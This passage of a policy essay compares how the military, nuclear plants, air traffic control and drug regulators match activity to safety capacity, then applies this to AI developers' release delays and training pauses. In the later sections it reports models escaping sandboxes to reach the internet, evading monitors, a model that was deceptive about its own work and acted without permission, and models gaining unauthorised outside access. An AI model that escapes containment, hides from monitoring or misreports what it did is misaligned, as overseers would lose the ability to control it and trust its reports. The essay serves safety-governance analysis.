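Both exceptions tie the missing work to a specific group of users. The get-well plan also attaches money to the deadline, which makes the deadline harder to miss and lets others check whether the Army is keeping its promise. A plan like this is much weaker if the harm cannot be undone. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot recall the copies the way the Army can recall a faulty radio.

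### The Navy's collisions in 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Two months later USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten more. Both destroyers were based in Japan, where the Navy had been short of training time for years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned in 2015 that the schedules of US Navy cruisers and destroyers based in Japan included no dedicated training periods. Demand for the ships was so high that crews trained when they could between other tasks. By June 2017, according to GAO's testimony to Congress that September, 37% of the crews' warfare certifications had expired, including some for seamanship, more than five times the share in 2015.

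The Navy allowed ships with expired certifications to keep sailing under waivers. These were "risk assessment mitigation plans", which explained in writing how a crew would manage the gap until it could train. The process resembled the planning procedure on paper, since it identified the shortfall, described the risk and involved a more senior officer. But the Navy kept approving the plans while the training backlog grew, and the waivers became routine.

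The Navy's own review, published in late 2017, found that a "can-do" culture had led crews and headquarters to take on missions without enough regard for readiness. It said risks had built up gradually until people no longer recognised them. An officer who asked for a ship to stay in port would have had to turn down a definite mission to avoid an accident that might never happen. After the collisions, the Navy cancelled the existing mitigation plans and checked the readiness of the ships based in Japan.

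Navy investigators found that crew mistakes were the immediate cause of the collisions. The Fitzgerald's watch team failed to follow basic rules for avoiding other ships, and sailors on the McCain were confused about which console controlled the steering. Crews with valid certifications could have made the same mistakes, so the expired certifications do not prove what caused the collisions. But training and certification exist to find and correct weaknesses in such basic skills, and the Navy had let many of the checks lapse on the ships it was using hardest.

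The failure is evidence against relying on paperwork to control a shortfall. Senior officers already had enough information to see that training was behind, because GAO had told them and the waivers were in their own files. They needed either more ships and time or permission to carry out fewer missions.

### Less testing and a preference for speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to independently oversee how weapons are tested in realistic conditions. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year and said that much of the office's work was redundant or not required by law.

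The cut reduced the Pentagon's ability to check the armed services' test plans and to tell Congress independently whether a weapon works. It did not halve the number of tests, because the services carry out most of them. If some of the Pentagon's checking was redundant, losing it may have done little harm. But a service that wants its new weapon approved has a reason to interpret its own results favourably, and an understaffed office will find it harder to notice when this happens.

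The department went further in its January 2026 AI strategy, which ranks the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of imperfectly aligned AI. The department aims to give the military the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also treats testing and certification requirements as possible obstacles, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

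There is a serious argument for treating delay as a risk. Soldiers can die in a war because a useful system arrived late, and a safety process that counts only the harm from using a system leaves out those deaths. The category "risk to mission" exists for this reason. But the right balance between speed and safety differs greatly from one use to another. A model that summarises supply reports can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone, while a model that helps choose targets cannot. Officials would assess the two separately under the usual rules for accepting risk. A general instruction that slowness is the greater risk favours faster deployment in both cases before anyone has looked at the evidence.

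Thirty days is also little time for the testing that the strategy would still need. The European Union's benchmark of 20 business days would take up nearly all of it.

### What the procedure depends on

Military planning assumes that one person is in charge. *Joint Planning* says that commanders own the planning process, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". If a commander accepts a risk, everyone knows whose decision it was. An AI company, by contrast, may divide the same decision among executives, a board and several committees.

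The commander also needs a higher headquarters that can send more resources, reduce the task or refuse permission. Reporting a shortfall helps little if the people above can do none of these things, or if they want the operation to go ahead as much as the people below do. The Navy had many higher headquarters in 2017, but they faced the same demand for ships as the crews did. A company's chief executive may take safety seriously but have nobody above them who can supply more testers or delay a competitor's launch.

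Finally, people have to report shortfalls honestly. NATO's doctrine calls for a culture of trust and transparency in planning, but a doctrine cannot create one. An officer who reports a shortfall may look less capable than a colleague who promises to manage. If officers who promise to manage get promoted, headquarters will receive fewer reports of shortfalls even as the shortfalls grow.

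## How nuclear power, aviation and drug regulation match activity to safety capacity

Officers who report a shortfall may pay for their honesty, so a safety rule is stronger if it takes effect without anyone having to complain. Some civilian industries have rules of this kind. Others keep their workload fixed and check each case less thoroughly when staff run short. Simple arithmetic forces the choice:

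safety capacity = number of cases × scrutiny per case

Ten inspectors who each work 40 hours a week can together spend 20 hours on each of 20 aircraft. If four of them leave, the remaining six can inspect 12 aircraft just as thoroughly, or all 20 for 12 hours each.

### Nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must work while the reactor runs and what the operators must do when some of it fails. In one plant's specifications, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the minimum electrical supply is two transformers and two diesel generators with 40,000 gallons of fuel. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. If the outside power supply fails, the generators start automatically and power the safety equipment, according to the NRC's standard specifications (2001).

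Suppose one generator breaks. Another plant's specification, also published by the NRC, sets these limits:

- Within 24 hours, the operators must either establish that the other generator does not share the fault or test it.
- Within 7 days, they must have the broken generator working again.
- Within 14 days of first falling short, the plant must meet the whole requirement again, whatever else has broken in the meantime.

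If the operators miss a limit, they must shut the reactor down.

Without the 14-day limit, a plant could meet every repair deadline and still never have all its equipment working. For example, a power line could fail on day 6, and the generator could return on day 7 and break again on day 8, before the line is repaired. The Navy's expired certifications had no such limit. The limit has critics in the nuclear industry, and the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, proposed changes to limits of this type in the standard specifications (TSTF, 2005).

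The same specification sets out an exception in advance. A generator that is out of service only because workers have drained its storage tank for cleaning may stay out for 14 days, provided its smaller day tank holds enough fuel.

If both generators fail, the operators have far less time. Under an NRC specification for a different plant, they have two hours to restore the generators. If they can't, they must bring the reactor to hot standby within 12 hours and to a cold condition within 36. Because a hurried shutdown carries its own risks, they do not shut the reactor down immediately.

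Engineers can defend these numbers. In its documents for the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC justifies the seven days by citing the remaining power sources, a reasonable repair time and the low probability of an accident in that period. To illustrate the last reason with invented numbers, suppose an accident requiring the generators happens once in 1,000 years and the remaining generator fails to start once in 50 attempts. The chance of an accident in a given week is then about 1 in 52,000, and the chance of an accident in which the remaining generator also fails to start is about 1 in 2.6 million. Allowing 14 days would double the risk.

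Federal regulations also require a plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. Specifications typically let a crew fall below the minimum for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, as long as the plant immediately looks for a replacement.

Shutdown is also the default when a plant enters a condition that its specifications do not cover, although the industry has sought more flexibility. A draft by TSTF (2021) would in some circumstances give plants extra time to make repairs or ask the NRC for relief before starting to shut down.

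An automatic rule works only if somebody detects the fault. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, might be cracked, but nobody had proved that anything was broken, so no automatic deadline applied. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year, but the owner asked for more time and the NRC agreed to mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

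### Air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and employs air traffic controllers. During a government shutdown in autumn 2025, controllers had to work without pay from October 3, and many stopped coming to work. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) cited safety concerns reported by users of the system, signs of stress at 40 busy airports, and fatigue caused by unpredictable staffing. It ordered airlines to cut their domestic daytime flights at those airports in steps. Staffing recovered before the last steps took effect.

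| From | Planned cut | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| November 7 | 4% | 4% |
| November 11 | 6% | 6% |
| November 13 | 8% | 6% |
| November 14 | 10% | 6% |
| November 15 | 10% | 3% |
| November 17 | 10% | None |

The FAA tracked "staffing triggers", which Mahomet Daily describes as alerts that a facility has too few controllers for normal service. Travel Weekly's *FAA lifts emergency flight reduction order* reports 81 triggers on November 8 and one on November 16. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) explains that staffing had stayed high enough to reduce the stress on the system.

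Actual cancellations differed from these percentages. They peaked above 10%, well over the required cut, and fell to 0.25% on November 16, when the requirement was 3%. On the worst day, November 9, airlines cancelled more than 2,900 flights, but Yamat and Funk (2025), in *Normal airline service resumes Monday at 6am ET, FAA says*, attribute these cancellations to bad weather and the controller shortage as well as the order. This makes it hard to tell how much the order reduced traffic, and even harder to tell whether it prevented an accident.

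The order was also less automatic than a nuclear specification. The FAA had not announced in advance how many staffing triggers would lead to a cut, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy did not publish the safety data behind the decision. Officials had to decide whether the system was under too much strain during a political fight over the shutdown.

Still, the FAA removed some of the airlines' reasons to resist. Airlines normally risk losing unused take-off and landing slots, so the agency promised to count the cancelled flights as flown. The Justice Department said it was not inclined to bring antitrust cases over airlines' cooperation on the cuts, provided the airlines' lawyers attended the discussions. Every major competitor had to cut by the same percentage. An AI developer that delays a release on its own has none of these protections.

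Enforcement was weak. The FAA could seek up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit, but it closed its investigation without fining any airline. The FAA found that all airlines except one had substantially complied, and it gave that one a warning, according to Reuters' *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* (2026).

Cutting flights was the fastest response because new controllers take years to train. *DOT Launches Audit of FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* (Katz, 2026) reports that more than 30% of trainees at the FAA's academy failed in the 2024 fiscal year and that the academy was itself short of instructors. The agency has since limited flights in ordinary times too, capping traffic at Chicago's O'Hare airport from June to October 2026, partly because of the controller shortage. The cap removed more than 300 of the roughly 3,080 daily flights airlines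 had planned, according to AFAR's *A Major U.S. Airport Is Being Forced to Cut Hundreds of Flights* (2026).

### Drug review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the opposite approach when its reviewers could not keep up. Until 1992 it had no deadlines for deciding on new drugs, and patients and drug companies complained about the wait. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, which is now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

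The fees greatly increased the FDA's capacity to review drugs. By 2008 they paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law compels the FDA to meet the deadlines, but it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding if it missed too many.

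*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs approved in the two months before an FDA review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that the FDA or the maker later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs had these problems, so the estimates were very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

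FDA officials pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the result.

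A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals since 1950. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. The study then examined 337 drugs from the deadline era, taking account of the disease each drug treated, how new it was and how experienced its maker was. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high.

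In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed, writing that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also criticised the 2008 study, so he was hardly neutral, but this does not make the corrections wrong.

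Alternatively, reviewers may approve easy drugs quickly and take until the deadline over doubtful ones, which might have caused more safety problems however long the review lasted. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reports results that partly fit this explanation. Among drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, so a short review is evidently not dangerous in itself.

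Better evidence of rushing comes from dates that have nothing to do with a particular drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. A link between deadlines and harm seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, the three economists propose spreading approvals more evenly over time, or reviewing some drugs from busy periods again before final approval, to keep the benefits of speed while reducing the danger.

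### Aircraft certification

A regulator short of engineers can also delegate work to engineers at the company it regulates. The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, and in 2009 it gave Boeing authority to manage such employees itself. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing who worked under this arrangement. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA had no effective way to determine how many staff it needed for this oversight.

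In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused a new flight-control system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. The panel did not object to the regulator delegating work to Boeing, as long as the regulator stayed involved. It recommended checking whether the FAA office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

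The House transportation committee's 2020 report was harsher, calling the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and describing conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees acting for the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

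Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny. The two positions are partly compatible, because more FAA engineers would have helped only if they had known how powerful MCAS had become, and Boeing had not made this clear to them.

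Under rules Congress changed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical design decisions. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 of the aircraft a month, the same kind of control as limiting flights at a short-staffed airport. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production.

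### Cutting the work or thinning the checks

Nuclear operators and air traffic controllers reduce activity when they lose safety capacity. The remaining work gets roughly the same care as before, but the reduction immediately leads to lost electricity or stranded passengers. These visible effects give managers and politicians a reason to fix the shortage.

Deadlines make a shortage of FDA reviewers hard to see. If reviewers have too many applications, they make the same number of decisions but give each one less attention. Companies still get their decisions on time. Any harm appears years later, and researchers may still argue about whether the rush caused it. Delegation also makes a shortage hard to see, because the number of people checking the aircraft can stay the same while fewer of them are independent.

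But an FDA deadline only sets when reviewers should decide. If they are not satisfied, they can refuse approval, and the company cannot sell the drug. An AI company that releases on schedule unless somebody objects does not need anyone's approval first.

### Can organisations stay reliable under pressure?

An organisation might avoid this choice if its people could handle heavy demand without making more mistakes. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that some organisations come close. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and Navy aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work fast with few serious failures. In quiet periods, people followed the chain of command and standard procedures. When the pace rose, they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, even if that person was junior. They trained constantly,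 checked one another's work and rewarded people for reporting mistakes.

Charles Perrow had argued the opposite in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some technologies, small faults combine in ways nobody expects and spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, however good the staff, and that extra safety devices could increase the danger by adding complexity.

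Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found many near misses that supported Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence because he thought it was an intruder. The sabotage alarm went to other bases, but at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead. Pilots of nuclear-armed fighters were preparing to take off when an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that military units had reasons to hide such incidents, so they learned less from them than La Porte's theory predicts.

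La Porte and Gene Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never promised freedom from accidents. They had described how certain organisations achieved unusually good safety records, which does not show that every organisation can. Their reply makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears, but leaves open which other organisations could achieve similar records.

Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson pointed out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations?* (2004) that air traffic control keeps large safety margins between aircraft, so a single mistake rarely leads straight to a collision. Controllers can also hold planes on the ground when the sky gets too crowded. Their reliability therefore depends partly on being able to reduce their workload, so it is poor evidence that good people can cope with any amount of work. The Navy's experience supports a similar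 conclusion, since the carriers that impressed La Porte trained constantly, while the destroyers that collided in 2017 had gone without dedicated training time.

### What AI development lacks

AI developers cannot simply copy a nuclear specification, because they do not know how often their models will fail. Nuclear plants test the same types of generator month after month, so engineers can estimate how often one will fail to start and how much risk is added by running the plant for a week without it. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new model can fail in new ways. Test results may also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

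No one has established a minimum staffing level for AI safety. Nuclear companies can put operators through simulated accidents to see whether a smaller crew copes. NuScale, which designs small reactors, did this to justify having fewer operators per reactor. No comparable experiment shows how many evaluators or monitoring staff a developer needs for each release, or at what point a tired team starts to miss serious failures.

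In aviation, the FAA can also stop flights across the country, as it did in the ground stop covered by CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* (2026), and it can ground every aircraft of one type. No regulator has an established routine for stopping all use of an AI model within hours, even where the law lets officials restrict it.

Having the power to ground a fleet does not ensure that a regulator will use it promptly. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

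Developers could still limit growth when safety work falls behind, even without knowing their models' failure rates. The FAA cut flights after counting the facilities that were short of controllers, without calculating the probability of a collision. A developer can likewise count unread monitoring alerts and absent reviewers, and set limits in advance above which it will stop adding users until the team catches up.

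## Delaying a release or pausing development

A developer whose safety work has fallen behind can delay a release or pause development. Delaying a release postpones public access, but staff may continue training and using the model. A delay would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Pausing development also stops some of the internal training and use.

Waiting is the natural option to consider first, because a developer that waits can still choose any of the others later.

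### What waiting buys

Delay works best when testers know what to do and lack only the time to do it. OpenAI's testers were in roughly this position in 2025, after the company cut the time they had for testing. One told the Financial Times that this was the time to be more cautious, City AM reported.

A developer can also use the time to build something it lacks, such as a better-isolated computer system or a harder set of tests, but this requires people with the time and skill to do it. The extra weeks are also wasted if the outside testers are already booked by another developer.

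The shortfall can grow during a delay. If a developer holds back one model but keeps training the next, its testers may finish with the first just as a stronger model arrives that needs longer tests. Pausing training avoids this, but a broader pause can also stop safety work, since most evaluations involve running the model.

Waiting also costs money and leaves people without a product that might help them. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards in 2026 had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

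### Ending on a date or on a condition

A date-based delay ends on a chosen day. Customers and outside testers can plan around that date, but the release then goes ahead whether or not the safety work is finished.

A condition-based delay ends when the developer has the evidence it was waiting for, such as 300,000 trials without a failure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, favours this approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that slowing down should mean developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

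The weakness of a condition is that someone has to judge whether the developer has met it. "When we are confident" could mean almost anything, and a developer losing money each week has a reason to become confident sooner. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

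A condition can also be so demanding that the delay works as a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 open letter, with over 50,000 signatories, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

Developers can combine the two kinds of delay by setting a written condition for release and a date for checking progress, and agreeing that the delay continues if the evidence is still missing on that date. They then have to make a decision on that date, but the model is not released by default. Repair deadlines at US nuclear plants work in a similar way.

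### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

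OpenAI had another reason for caution by August 7, when it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error, rewarding good results. During the pause, staff strengthened the isolation of the research systems, tried to break out of them, and extended monitoring to more of the models' activity. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence of alignment first.

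During the pause, OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs and evaluations, which it needed to test its safeguards. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), which describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

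Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI prioritised moving safety and alignment work, which was sensible because the company needed the results of that work to decide whether it could safely restart the rest.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reported encouraging evidence about Astra's alignment. The company had given models very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

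But OpenAI did not say that it restarted the run because of this result, and it published no threshold for the evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company met its original condition or settled for less. Neither the August nor the September post names who ordered the pause or the restart. Under the framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

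### The second pause

On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, another model in training got onto the internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The model reached a public chatbot and sent it a simple question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

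OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's two conditions for ending the pause, which were confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming of the system. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. The fixes applied to research systems, which are separate from the ones customers use.

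OpenAI restarted on October 1 and says the pause lasted 11 days. The wider halt may have been shorter, since the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision behind it to September 25.

OpenAI published better evidence for this restart than for the one in August. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, with code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, and it reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

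Harder routes may remain, and OpenAI accepts that future models could find other gaps. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) points out that the company itself judged the protections good enough. An outside check might have been useful. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

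The September incident is also a partial test of what the first pause achieved. Monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run. Under OpenAI's own August procedure, staff were expected to pause serious cases that they could not dismiss as a false alarm within 30 minutes. So the company had become better at noticing trouble, but had improved less at containing or stopping it.

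In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job running AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and that no job gets any output if Control Room itself breaks down. The 35 seconds do not include the time people or monitors take to decide to stop a job. Still, a developer that can quickly stop a single job may not need to stop everything as often.

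According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It also runs its most advanced training without live internet access.

Days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, testers had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI already had enough evidence to decide against release, and waiting longer would not have improved the model, so the company hoped to do more training on the same base model.

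### When a release cannot be undone

Delay is especially valuable before a release that the developer cannot reverse. In summer 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The first delay was about a month. In July, a week before the new date, OpenAI postponed the release again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

This time Altman gave no end date, saying that OpenAI did not know how long the work would take. He said the company could not take the model back once it was out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an ordinary online model can still block requests or withdraw the model.

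The delay put OpenAI at a visible competitive disadvantage. On the day OpenAI announced it, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Many people regard a willingness to stop as the test of a safety policy, because a promise of safeguards means little if the company would continue without them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that developers' policies share.

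The main objection is that a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both slow down. A developer that slows alone loses customers and influence, while one whose rival slows can gain by carrying on. Each therefore has a reason to carry on whatever the other does, and they end up in a race that neither wanted.

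This objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI still released Astra in September, despite its two-week pause. The objection is also weaker when a company has a clear lead. thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by holding back its most capable models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. thezvi wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing it, because an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law.

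Pausing can also help a company compete for staff. Freedman argued that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without the August pause. The competition argument also does not apply to people whose systems a model might break into during training, because they are safer if that developer stops, even if all the others continue.

Anthropic took a different position in August, arguing that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. This is consistent with Toner's view, because a developer that has already met a good safety standard gains little by waiting. That argument depends on whether the safeguards work as described. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic could reply that the models had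 not escaped from a sealed environment, but the mistake still suggests that it is harder for a company to follow safeguards than to write them.

Others think OpenAI did too little. Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objected that the company seemed to assume that training must continue and then tried to minimise incidents. He thought it should train models only if it could guarantee that they would not interfere with other people's systems. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards, which would mean OpenAI could not decide on its own when to restart.

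### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Some of the people building these models want governments to reduce what any one company loses by slowing down. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

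The letter's signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not ask anyone to pause now. OpenAI, which helped shape the wording, said that the world might need to slow AI progress at some point.

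Supporters want to prepare early for a possible pause because countries cannot quickly invent a way to check whether their rivals have stopped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi argues that without this groundwork, countries may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods. The FAA had an easier task when it cut flights in 2025, since it could give every airline the same order and count the departures.

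In September, after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. A large lead would also make a short pause less risky, but only if the government could measure the lead and trust that the pause would end before China caught up.

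## Releasing to fewer people or under stricter safeguards

A developer that will not delay a release can plan one that needs less safety evidence. It can give fewer people access or leave out some functions, so that it has fewer safety claims to support. If testing cannot rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer can also assume that it has and release it with the safeguards for the higher level.

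### What a narrower release saves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will tolerate one seriously harmful session a day. If the public will use the model for 10 million sessions a day, the failure rate must be at most 1 in 10 million, and by the rule of three the developer needs about 30 million trials without a failure to show that. If it first releases the model to 50 companies that run 10,000 sessions a day between them, the rate can be as high as 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 such trials to show. The reduction in testing is smaller if each failure does more harm, which is likely when the selected users get a version with fewer safeguards.

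Removing a function from a model can make a safety claim unnecessary. For example, if a model cannot open web pages, its developer does not need evidence about how it responds to malicious instructions hidden in them.

Companies also release some models later in certain regions, or not at all, though rarely because safety tests are missing. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these models later in the European Union than in the United States, or did not release them there at all. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Regional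 limits would do little against hacking, because attackers can reach computers in countries where the model is not on sale.

### Assuming the worst about Claude Opus 4

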